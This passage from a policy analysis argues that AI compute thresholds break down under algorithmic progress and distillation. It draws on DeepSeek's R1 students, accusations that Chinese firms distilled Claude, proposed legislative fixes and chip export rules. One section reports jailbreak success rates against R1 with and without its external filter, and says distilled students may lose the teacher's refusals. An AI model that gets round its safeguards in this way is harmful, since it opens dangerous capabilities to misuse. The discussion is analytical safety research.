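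The ideal threshold also moves in opposite directions for the two kinds of danger. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 operations in a year when the largest training run uses that much and the ability the legislature fears requires the same amount. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year and A grows threefold a year, then three years later the largest run uses 6.4 × 10^26 operations and the feared ability requires 3.7 × 10^23. The threshold is now 64 times too low to single out the frontier and 27 times too high to catch the ability, so it covers many models that are years behind and misses some that have the feared ability.

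### Developers with a tenth of the compute

The claim that leaders keep their advantage rests on the assumption that everyone gains equally from better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tests this assumption on developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, a group that includes most Chinese companies and most developers that publish their models' weights. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

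If developers use equally good methods, the equation in the 2025 benchmark paper predicts that those with a tenth of the leaders' compute will trail by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points of capability. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 points a year, so this gap amounts to about eight months, or six to ten months with the other values of k. It should stay the same for as long as the ratio of compute does.

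Epoch AI finds a roughly constant lag for models with published weights, and its author guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much either. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove it, because the same lag could arise if leaders were better at inventing methods and followers made up the difference by learning from the leaders' models. The author thinks something like this is happening. Both sides benefit from published methods, since leaders read followers' papers too, but training on a stronger model's outputs mainly helps the follower. It narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

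Leading developers may gain more from new methods, because an improvement that works best at large scale is worth most to whoever trains the largest models, and because developers need compute to find out which ideas work. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago reviewed the research, ran some small tests, and concluded that the largest past advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. However, a developer that is short of compute has more reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek has found several.

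DeepSeek also illustrates both kinds of danger. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took about 4 × 10^25. Within months, R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. If the estimates are right, o1 was at four times the EU's threshold and R1 was below half of it. Because DeepSeek published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could then run R1. If o1 had had an ability that was dangerous in itself, the threshold would have kept that ability out of unregulated hands for only those few months. If the worry was about the next generation of models, OpenAI was still the company to watch, since it was already training them.

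The largest runs do not always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If frontier runs in 2026 take between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 operations, as the projection in the previous section suggests, an equally capable model trained with a fifth of the compute would take between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but its lower part is below California's. A threshold meant to cover frontier models therefore needs to be several times lower than the largest current runs, and California's may no longer have that margin if those runs have grown more slowly than projected.

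American companies are building data centres that could widen the gap in compute in the near term, according to Epoch AI, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. A wider gap would make training compute a better guide to which models are the most advanced, but it would not raise the compute needed for an ability that the leaders have already demonstrated.

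## How distillation transfers capability to a model below the threshold

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a leader's model and can thereby acquire an ability that the leader has already demonstrated. A capable model can therefore stay below a compute threshold without any general improvement in training methods.

### From teacher to student

In distillation, a developer trains a teacher model, and the same developer or another one then trains a student model on the teacher's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, learned by trial and error. In each of 10,400 rounds, it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million attempts in all. A program checked the final answers, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. DeepSeek later used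 R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on them. The examples already contained lines of reasoning that work, so the students did not have to discover them.

A student can learn from the teacher's probabilities or from its text. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and everything else 2 per cent. A developer who can see these figures can train the student to match all of them, by reducing

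loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. A developer who has only the text sees one token, c, and reduces −ln q_c instead. Usually c is Canberra, and the student learns nothing about Sydney being the likeliest mistake. But if the teacher completes the sentence many times, about 90 per cent of the completions contain Canberra and 8 per cent Sydney, and the average of −ln q_c approaches the first formula. Text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but the student needs more of it.

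A developer can always see the output probabilities of its own models, but customers of another company's model normally get little more than text. Training on a rival's model therefore usually means training on the text it generates. Epoch AI considers it inaccurate to call this distillation, but DeepSeek and most people in the policy debate use the term this way.

### A ledger with three entries

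Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 100 billion tokens for a student model with 100 billion parameters, which also trains on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating takes about two.

| Entry | Calculation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
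| Teacher's training | 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's writing | 2 × 10^12 × 10^11 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Student's training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.01 × 10^13 | 6.1 × 10^24 |
| Whole chain | | 9.6 × 10^25 |

If another company owns the teacher, the EU's guidelines count only the computation used to generate the training data and train the student. This comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the 10^25 threshold, although the whole process, including the teacher's own training, took 15 times as much.

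The teacher's text generation is usually the smallest entry in the compute count. In this example, the teacher would have to generate about 1.5 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as it does here, before the total reached the EU's threshold. But generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher, took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

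Learning from probabilities can take more computation. Having the teacher process all 10 trillion tokens of the student's ordinary text would take 2 × 10^25 operations, three times as many as the student's own training. A developer can avoid most of this by training teacher and student side by side, because the teacher computes its probabilities during training anyway. Meta used a method of this kind, "codistillation", to train Maverick, its mid-sized Llama 4 model, with a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher.

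Other models can benefit from a teacher model's computation without any record of it. Guo and colleagues write that R1's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have indirectly picked up knowledge. They add that DeepSeek did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of pre-training. Nobody could say how many of OpenAI's operations to count toward R1's total because of such pages.

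Neither total in the example measures what the student can do. Using the total for the whole chain implies that the student is at least as capable as its teacher, and it counts the same operations repeatedly if several students share one teacher. Using the student's own total implies that it learned everything from ordinary text. A more useful figure is the compute it would take to train an equally good model from scratch, for which Pistillo and Villalobos borrow the term *adjusted compute*. Dividing it by the student's actual compute gives the factor by which distillation reduced the compute needed, which is one part of the algorithmic efficiency A in E = A × C.

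### What DeepSeek's students kept

DeepSeek's results show how the student's size affects what it learns. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is the set of difficult science questions on which o1 beat GPT-4o. The second column gives the number of parameters used for each token, which for R1 is 37 billion of its 671 billion.

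| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Share of the teacher's GPQA margin over guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 52% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 19% |

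GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The smallest student scored 33.8 per cent, which is only nine points better than guessing, even though it is nearly half of the teacher's score.

Guo and colleagues' smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o in mathematics, by 28.9 to 9.3 per cent on AIME and by 83.9 to 74.6 on MATH. It lost by 33.8 to 49.9 on GPQA and by 16.9 to 32.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Guo and colleagues call it remarkable that a model of this size outperforms the best closed models, but their results support this only for mathematics.

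Part of each student's score comes from its own pre-training, because DeepSeek started from finished Qwen models. To isolate the effect of distillation, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME (mathematics), 55.0 on GPQA (science) and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench (programming), while the distilled version scored 72.6, 62.1 and 57.2. Distillation added much more to mathematics and programming than to science questions, which depend more on knowledge the student must already have.

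The distillation also took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the examples contain around four billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through them takes the 32-billion-parameter student about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, or 18 days on one H100 chip at half its peak speed. Training R1 took about 5,000 times as much compute. The full saving is smaller, because the student also needed a pre-trained base, and a base with 32 billion parameters takes nearly as much compute to pre-train as one that, like R1's, uses 37 billion per token.

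Users can recover some of what a small student lost by using more compute on each answer. When the 7-billion-parameter student attempts each AIME problem 64 times and the most common answer is taken, its score rises from 55.5 to 83.3 per cent. That is above the 79.8 per cent that R1 scores in a single attempt, but it takes roughly 12 times the computation if the answers are equally long. Majority voting also raises R1's own score, to 86.7 per cent. The method suits questions with a single short answer, and is much less useful for long practical tasks, where there are no short answers to tally.

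### How much compute distillation saves

DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's 2018 language model BERT, gave an early and very optimistic picture of distillation. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and its training used 3 per cent as much compute as BERT's. Under a rule that counted only DistilBERT's training, the compute would have been 97 per cent lower than BERT's, even though training both models took 3 per cent more than training BERT alone.

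Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to tenfold. They cite students much smaller than their teachers, such as TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, and then assume that a student ten times smaller can have comparable abilities. DeepSeek's scores do not support that assumption, since the 7-billion-parameter student is only about five times smaller than its teacher and had already lost half of its margin on GPQA. Pistillo and Villalobos also make a more relevant comparison by plotting the performance of distilled and ordinary models against compute. The best distilled models in that plot match ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

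An April 2026 essay by Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's distilled models with ordinary models on the same tests. An ordinary model would need perhaps hundreds of times more pre-training compute, or at least "multiple orders of magnitude" more, to match their MATH scores, but only several times more to match their GPQA scores. This gap suggests that the compute saved on one test can differ greatly from the saving across everything a model does.

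Two cases suggest how much distillation can help across a range of abilities. Olmo 3, a family of openly published models, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers made other improvements besides distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the gap is much larger on some benchmarks.

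Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can bring a developer close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. This is a reasonable reading of thin evidence. One case is measured in tokens and another in parameters, and neither measure converts easily into operations.

The student model in the ledger illustrates how a saving of that size affects a threshold. The table uses the equation from the 2025 benchmark paper to convert the remaining difference in adjusted compute into months, based on the 0.55 points a year by which the frontier has been rising.

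| Saving from distillation | Student's adjusted compute | Months behind the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 5 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 10 times | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1 |

With any of the three savings, the student performs like a model above the EU's threshold while its counted compute stays below it. The figures in months are only as reliable as that equation, and they assume the student is equally good at everything, which small students are not.

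### Breadth, recall and reinforcement learning

A model stores factual knowledge in its parameters, so a small model can hold less of it. OpenAI's mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of facts. An author at Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distillation therefore works best for a developer who wants one narrow ability and can give up the others.

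Benchmark scores may also make students look more capable than they are. A developer chooses which questions to ask the teacher, and questions that resemble a well-known test will raise the student's score on that test more than they raise the ability it is meant to measure. A regulator comparing a teacher and its student should use questions that the student's developer has not seen.

Distillation is also limited in *agentic* work, where a model acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser. According to Epoch AI, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, thinks good reasoning across many environments typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled models were trained without any reinforcement learning because Guo and colleagues wanted to show what distillation could do by itself. They expect that adding reinforcement learning could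 raise the scores substantially.

Distillation and reinforcement learning also help each other. DeepSeek's early attempts to train a small, 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone failed because the model repeated itself and could not make use of long reasoning. A later attempt used a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics and raised the model's AIME score from 7.9 to 22.3 per cent. The distilled student of the same size scored 55.5 per cent, though it started from a different base model.

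A strong model can also help train a weaker one through reinforcement learning, by writing the tasks or grading the attempts. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used models to generate training environments for its Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes, and that current counting rules do not neatly capture such work. The compute the weaker model uses to practise on the tasks still counts toward its own total.

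A student trained this way can surpass its teacher. In *kickstarting*, an agent learns partly from a trained teacher and partly from its own experience. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which a kickstarted agent needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and then exceeded that agent's final score by 42 per cent. The experiment used reinforcement learning agents, so the size of the gain may differ for language models.

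### Dangerous skills and refusals

In h(M, A), distillation greatly increases A, the inputs that the threshold leaves out. How much of the teacher's hazard the student inherits depends on which ability is dangerous. GPQA, which covers graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, is the closest of these tests to the knowledge behind a chemical or biological weapon. On GPQA, the student nearly as large as its teacher kept 80 per cent of the teacher's margin over guessing, and the one a fifth as large kept about half. But the score is a weak guide to whether a model could help somebody through months of laboratory work. That work requires broad recall and the ability to find faults in an experiment, which small students tend to lose. A narrow skill that leaves a clear written record, such as finding one kind of software flaw, should transfer more easily, provided that the teacher does not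 refuse to demonstrate it.

The teacher's safeguards are less likely to pass to the student, because some of them can be outside the model. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions about topics such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, and another AI model judged 25.2 per cent of its answers unsafe. With DeepSeek's separate filtering system switched on, the figure was 8.5 per cent. When the testers added "jailbreak" instructions, wording meant to get round a model's refusals, 85.9 per cent of answers were unsafe without the filter and 4.3 per cent with it.

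Most of R1's protection against a determined user therefore comes from the filter outside the model. A student model trained on R1's answers does not acquire that filter, and neither does anyone who downloads R1. The student can learn R1's own refusals only if the training examples include some, and a collection of solved math and programming problems contains few requests that a teacher model would refuse.

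Distillation could even remove refusals that the student already had. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning can damage a public model's protections, and DeepSeek distilled R1 by fine-tuning models that other companies had published. The safety scores quoted here are for R1 itself, so they do not show how far this happened to its students. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) asserts, without giving measurements, that models distilled without permission are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". The claim is well founded for filters and account checks, which a student cannot copy. It is plausible for refusals, but the outcome depends on the training examples and on what the student's developer does afterwards.

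An evaluator could directly test how much of the teacher's skill and how much of its tendency to refuse passed to the student. The evaluator would give the same dangerous requests to the teacher, the student and the student's base model, once in a form that tests skill and once in a form that tests refusal, and compare the results. Compute thresholds do not require this test for a student that stays below them.

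### Distilling one's own model

According to Anthropic, leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. In this case, the teacher may already be above the threshold, and its developer has tested it and assessed its risks. Those tests give a rough upper limit on what a student trained only by copying can do. They don't show whether the student refuses dangerous requests, so the developer would need to test that separately. It has the staff and methods to do so, and in the EU the student may share its teacher's duties.

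An unreleased teacher is a harder case. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a distilled version that falls below it. Whether this avoids the duties depends on how well regulators check for unreleased models. A developer can also have ordinary reasons for the same arrangement. Meta used Behemoth to train its smaller Llama 4 models, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company later discussed dropping Behemoth's planned open release.

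DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, into base models that Alibaba or Meta had pre-trained. If Alibaba pre-trained its 32-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for R1's base, pre-training took 2.8 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's fine-tuning added about 0.03 per cent to that for each pass through the examples, far below the one-third at which the EU's guidelines would make DeepSeek responsible for the resulting model.

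### Training on a rival's outputs

When a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model, the company that tested the teacher has no control over the student and may not know it exists. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service. It attributed over 13 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the three had targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and tool use.

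CNN asked all three companies for comment, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) includes no reply from any of them. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and others in a memo to a US House committee, and DeepSeek had not responded publicly to that either. DeepSeek's earlier statement about OpenAI's text in its web data concerns the pre-training of one model and does not address Claude.

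Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its own student models. It reports Lambert's assessment that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Lambert's point about reinforcement learning still applies, so the data would have supplemented MiniMax's own training, not replaced it. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it used for its own students. That is a small amount for a company of its size, though a few well-chosen examples can be more useful than many ordinary ones.

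Later allegations involve more exchanges. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 10 September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, about nine times the February total for all three companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports more than 23 million for Moonshot over the same months and more than 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of systematically extracting data from American models since 2024.

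Most of the defense of the accused companies has come from others. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used way to compress models and said the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that China rejected the accusation and insisted its AI companies had progressed independently. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s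 Kimi K3*, reports that researchers outside the dispute also objected, pointing to a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations.

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the February accusations in a long debate about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. That debate matters for the companies' legal position, but the hazard depends mainly on how much the exchanges improved the students, which counts of exchanges don't measure. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has not published a comparison that would show this, such as the results of a similar model trained with and without Claude's text. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on the chips they need.

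Export controls resemble a compute threshold because they restrict compute to limit capability. Anthropic argues that the alleged distillation campaigns strengthen the case for these controls, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. The compute figures only partly support this argument. A student model needs many chips for its own pre-training and reinforcement learning, but copying a teacher's text can take as little as 18 chip-days. If the allegations are right, export controls still slow a follower down, but the follower gets more capability from each operation than one would expect from its total compute.

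Regulators can test Kimi K3 directly for dangerous skills, wherever it learned them, without settling the dispute. But they need a reason to pick it out for testing, and its compute total may not give them one.

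## Rules that tie the compute trigger back to capability

Legislators and researchers have proposed ways to make regulatory thresholds cover capable models that took little compute to train. Some proposals still count operations but change the threshold or which operations are included. Others measure the model's capabilities or the size of the company behind it. Several of these ideas reached the text of a bill, though lawmakers later removed some.

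### Lowering the number

The simplest way a compute threshold fails is by staying fixed while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Lowering the threshold every year would fix that, but it would also bring in smaller developers. The table shows how a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall under each of three rates of algorithmic progress. The cost column is based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million in chips for a run of 10^26 operations, and on the assumption that computation per dollar keeps doubling every two years.

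| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold after three years | Cost of chips for a run at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold left alone | 10^26 | $25 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $900,000 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $115,000 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $6,000 |

Only a large company can afford the training run in the top row, but a university department could afford the one in the third. The lowered threshold would also catch many harmless models. If efficiency has grown threefold a year, a laboratory still using three-year-old methods needs 10^26 operations to reach the capability the regulator fears. A model it trains with 3.7 × 10^24 operations has a twenty-seventh of the necessary effective compute, but the laboratory still has to comply. In December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 operations, fewer than 40 with models above 10^24,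 and hundreds of models above 10^23.

A fixed schedule for lowering the threshold requires a forecast of algorithmic progress. If a law is based on a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and the actual gain is sixfold, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. Letting an agency adjust the threshold avoids the need for a forecast. California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have had a state body set the compute figure from 2027, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can already amend the EU's threshold to account for better algorithms and hardware.

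The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let a federal official raise its compute threshold of 10^26 but not lower it, judging by the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Raising the threshold would keep the rule aimed at the largest training runs but make it worse at catching models with abilities that are dangerous in themselves.

Barnett warns that better algorithms could make compute rules infeasible. The warning concerns a much stricter use of a falling threshold, an international ban on training runs above a certain size. The ban works only if dangerous models need chip clusters large enough for inspectors to monitor, and if every model trained below the threshold is harmless. As algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models on small clusters that no one has registered. Inspectors then have to find and monitor these smaller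 clusters, while developers may learn to spread one run over several of them.

Barnett concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably also require restricting research into better algorithms. Governments might enforce these restrictions by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. These measures would largely fail if AI systems could do the research.

Barnett also says that rules relying on company reports may not require monitoring every training run. Such rules would run into trouble earlier and less dramatically, when small developers send the regulator more reports than its staff can read.

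### Counting more of the compute

Lowering the compute threshold does not help much when capability comes from operations the law doesn't count. Epoch AI and its co-authors at Google DeepMind think regular updates could keep up with progress in pre-training alone, but probably not with a training process that keeps gaining new stages. One example is the *reward model*, which grades another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Building one can require generating millions of answers, and they say current rules don't count any of that work.

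Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the 2023 US executive order count the compute used for fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used in the original training. They thought counting all of it would be impractical, because Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models alone.

The 15 per cent comes from asking how much extra training produces a detectable improvement. In the data they used, a model's error varies by about 1 per cent through chance, so they required an improvement of 2 per cent. If error falls with the 0.15th power of compute, the necessary increase is

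0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up. With an exponent of 0.1, the answer would be 22 per cent.

This rule's weakness is that it treats every extra operation as ordinary pre-training. A 15 per cent allowance would have exempted the reasoning training behind much of o1's lead over GPT-4o, because that training probably added less than 10 per cent to the compute. The EU and California count all fine-tuning by the developer, which is safer. This adds little work, because only developers near the threshold need an exact total.

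Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two rules for models trained with the help of a teacher model. One would cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for those students, to 10^24 operations in the EU. Either rule would cover the student described in the previous section, which was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations and whose teacher was trained with 9 × 10^25.

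Both rules would also cover weak models. The teacher rule would apply to a student with 1.5 billion parameters, although DeepSeek's student of that size kept little of its teacher's skill at science questions. The tenfold allowance is too large if distillation usually cuts the compute needed severalfold but less than tenfold. With a 2.5-fold saving, a student trained with 10^24 operations performs like an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the EU's main threshold.

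Proof is harder, because a company that trains on text from a rival's model seldom knows how much compute the rival used. If the company broke the rival's terms of service to get the text, it also has good reason not to disclose the model.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest another adjustment to the threshold for *model expansion*, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the larger version. This saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute, so they would halve the threshold for such models or, to be cautious, divide it by five. Each new shortcut would need its own adjustment, based on experiments that were not designed to measure the compute it saves.

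Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) lists questions that any fuller count of compute has to answer. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, the law has to say whether the repeated work counts twice. It also has to say how to count compute when a model keeps learning after release, so that using it also trains it. And if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold, the law has to say whether the successor inherits its predecessor's duties.

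Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer each question, but that states would answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. They also expect companies to exploit the details to stay just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with audits that add cost without improving safety. Their view of audits is too pessimistic when an audit finds uncounted compute that made a model more capable, but they are right that the rules would be complex.

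### Defining the threshold by performance

A legislature could avoid most of this accounting by writing the capability into the law, as early drafts of SB 1047 did. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks. The 16 May 2024 version specified that the comparison was with a model trained with that much compute in 2024.

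This clause would not have required anyone to forecast how fast algorithms would improve. If a better method later gave the same performance with 10^25 operations, the clause would still cover the model. It would also cover a distilled model, regardless of who had trained its teacher.

The clause was hard to apply because it required a comparison to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Pistillo and Villalobos knew of none even at the end of 2024. A developer would have had to estimate the scores of a model that might not exist. The nearest candidate is probably the later GPT-4.5, but its training compute has only been estimated by outsiders.

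The result also depends on the benchmark. DeepSeek's smallest student model beat GPT-4o in mathematics but lost to it in science and programming, so a developer and a regulator could each cite a common test that supported their side. Developers also need to know their duties before training, so they would have had to predict the scores of both their own model and the hypothetical one.

Lawmakers replaced the clause in the summer of 2024. According to the blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the old definition covered models with more than 10^26 operations *or* similar expected capabilities, and the new one covered models with more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. A developer could work out both figures before training. But the law no longer extended to efficient models that reached similar capabilities with fewer operations, and the cost condition could only narrow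 it further. That condition spared small companies as computation became cheaper, but it did not address better algorithms.

An August amendment added a $10 million minimum, which no agency could change, for fine-tuning someone else's covered model, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked whether a threshold should rest on cost and computation or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". By then the legislature had deleted the part of the definition that came closest to evaluating those risks.

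Ball and Ramakrishnan think the final bill's definition would almost certainly have excluded OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. The deleted clause might have covered it, depending on the benchmarks.

New York tried a narrower performance test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the final training run cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so someone would still have had to judge when capabilities were similar. The definition excluded a student model as large as its teacher. On a plain reading, it also excluded a student whose teacher only graded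 its outputs during reinforcement learning.

If the teacher of the student in the ledger had been slightly larger, and so above 10^26 operations, the clause would have covered the student only if it met the $5 million condition. Training the student takes about 3.4 million hours on an H100 chip at half its peak speed, so the run costs more than $5 million only if a chip rents for more than about $1.46 an hour. When rents fall, students need more compute to reach $5 million, so the clause would have covered fewer of them each year.

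A second, more important condition limited the act's duties to a "large developer" that had spent over $100 million on computation for training frontier models. A company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model under the act but had no duties under it. The distillation clause therefore mostly covered the small models that leading companies make from their own large ones. The amended act has no distillation clause (New York State Senate, 2026).

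The Center for Data Innovation has proposed that Congress direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and keep it current. This would remove the hypothetical 2024 model from the test, but it would also make coverage depend on how well and how quickly that body works.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has already tried limiting a product by its measured performance. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of computer chips that reached both a set arithmetic speed and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second on the links between chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. The company then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but were otherwise almost unchanged for AI work. After the rule changed, Nvidia introduced another chip, the H20.

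| Chip | Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 |

Link speed matters in training because a large model is spread over many chips, which exchange results at every step. Suppose a cluster of H100s spends 90 seconds out of every 100 on arithmetic and 10 waiting for the links. On H800s the wait grows to 22.5 seconds, so the same work takes 112.5 seconds and the cluster's output falls by 11 per cent. Engineers can reduce the loss by sending data while the arithmetic continues. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Nvidia cut the regulated link speed by more than half, but its customers lost much less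 of the capability that the rule was meant to restrict.

In October 2023 the government dropped link speed from the test. The new metric, total processing performance, is arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The A800 scores 16 × 312, or 4,992, just above the new upper limit of 4,800, and the H800 scores 15,824. The rule also limited performance density, the same figure divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not avoid the limit by using many small chips.

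Nvidia's H20 scores 2,368, about 1 per cent below the 2,400 at which the rule would have covered a chip of its density. Like a 249-gram drone, it is just under the limit, but in this case staying there meant 85 per cent less arithmetic speed than the H100, which greatly reduces what the chip can do for training.

The H20 kept the H100's full link speed and had faster memory. To write each token for a user, a chip has to read the parameters in use from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With 70 gigabytes of parameters to read, an H20 can write at most about 57 tokens a second for one user, and an H100 about 48. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them, at a time when developers were starting to get more capability by using more computation when running models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and for chips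 that matched its memory or link speed, though it began allowing sales again a few months later.

A better metric forced chipmakers to give up much more capability to stay below the threshold, and the change took a year. The case for doing the same with AI models is weaker because a model's abilities depend on the tools and computation its users give it, whereas an engineer can measure a chip's speed before it leaves the factory.

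### Using compute only to choose which models to test

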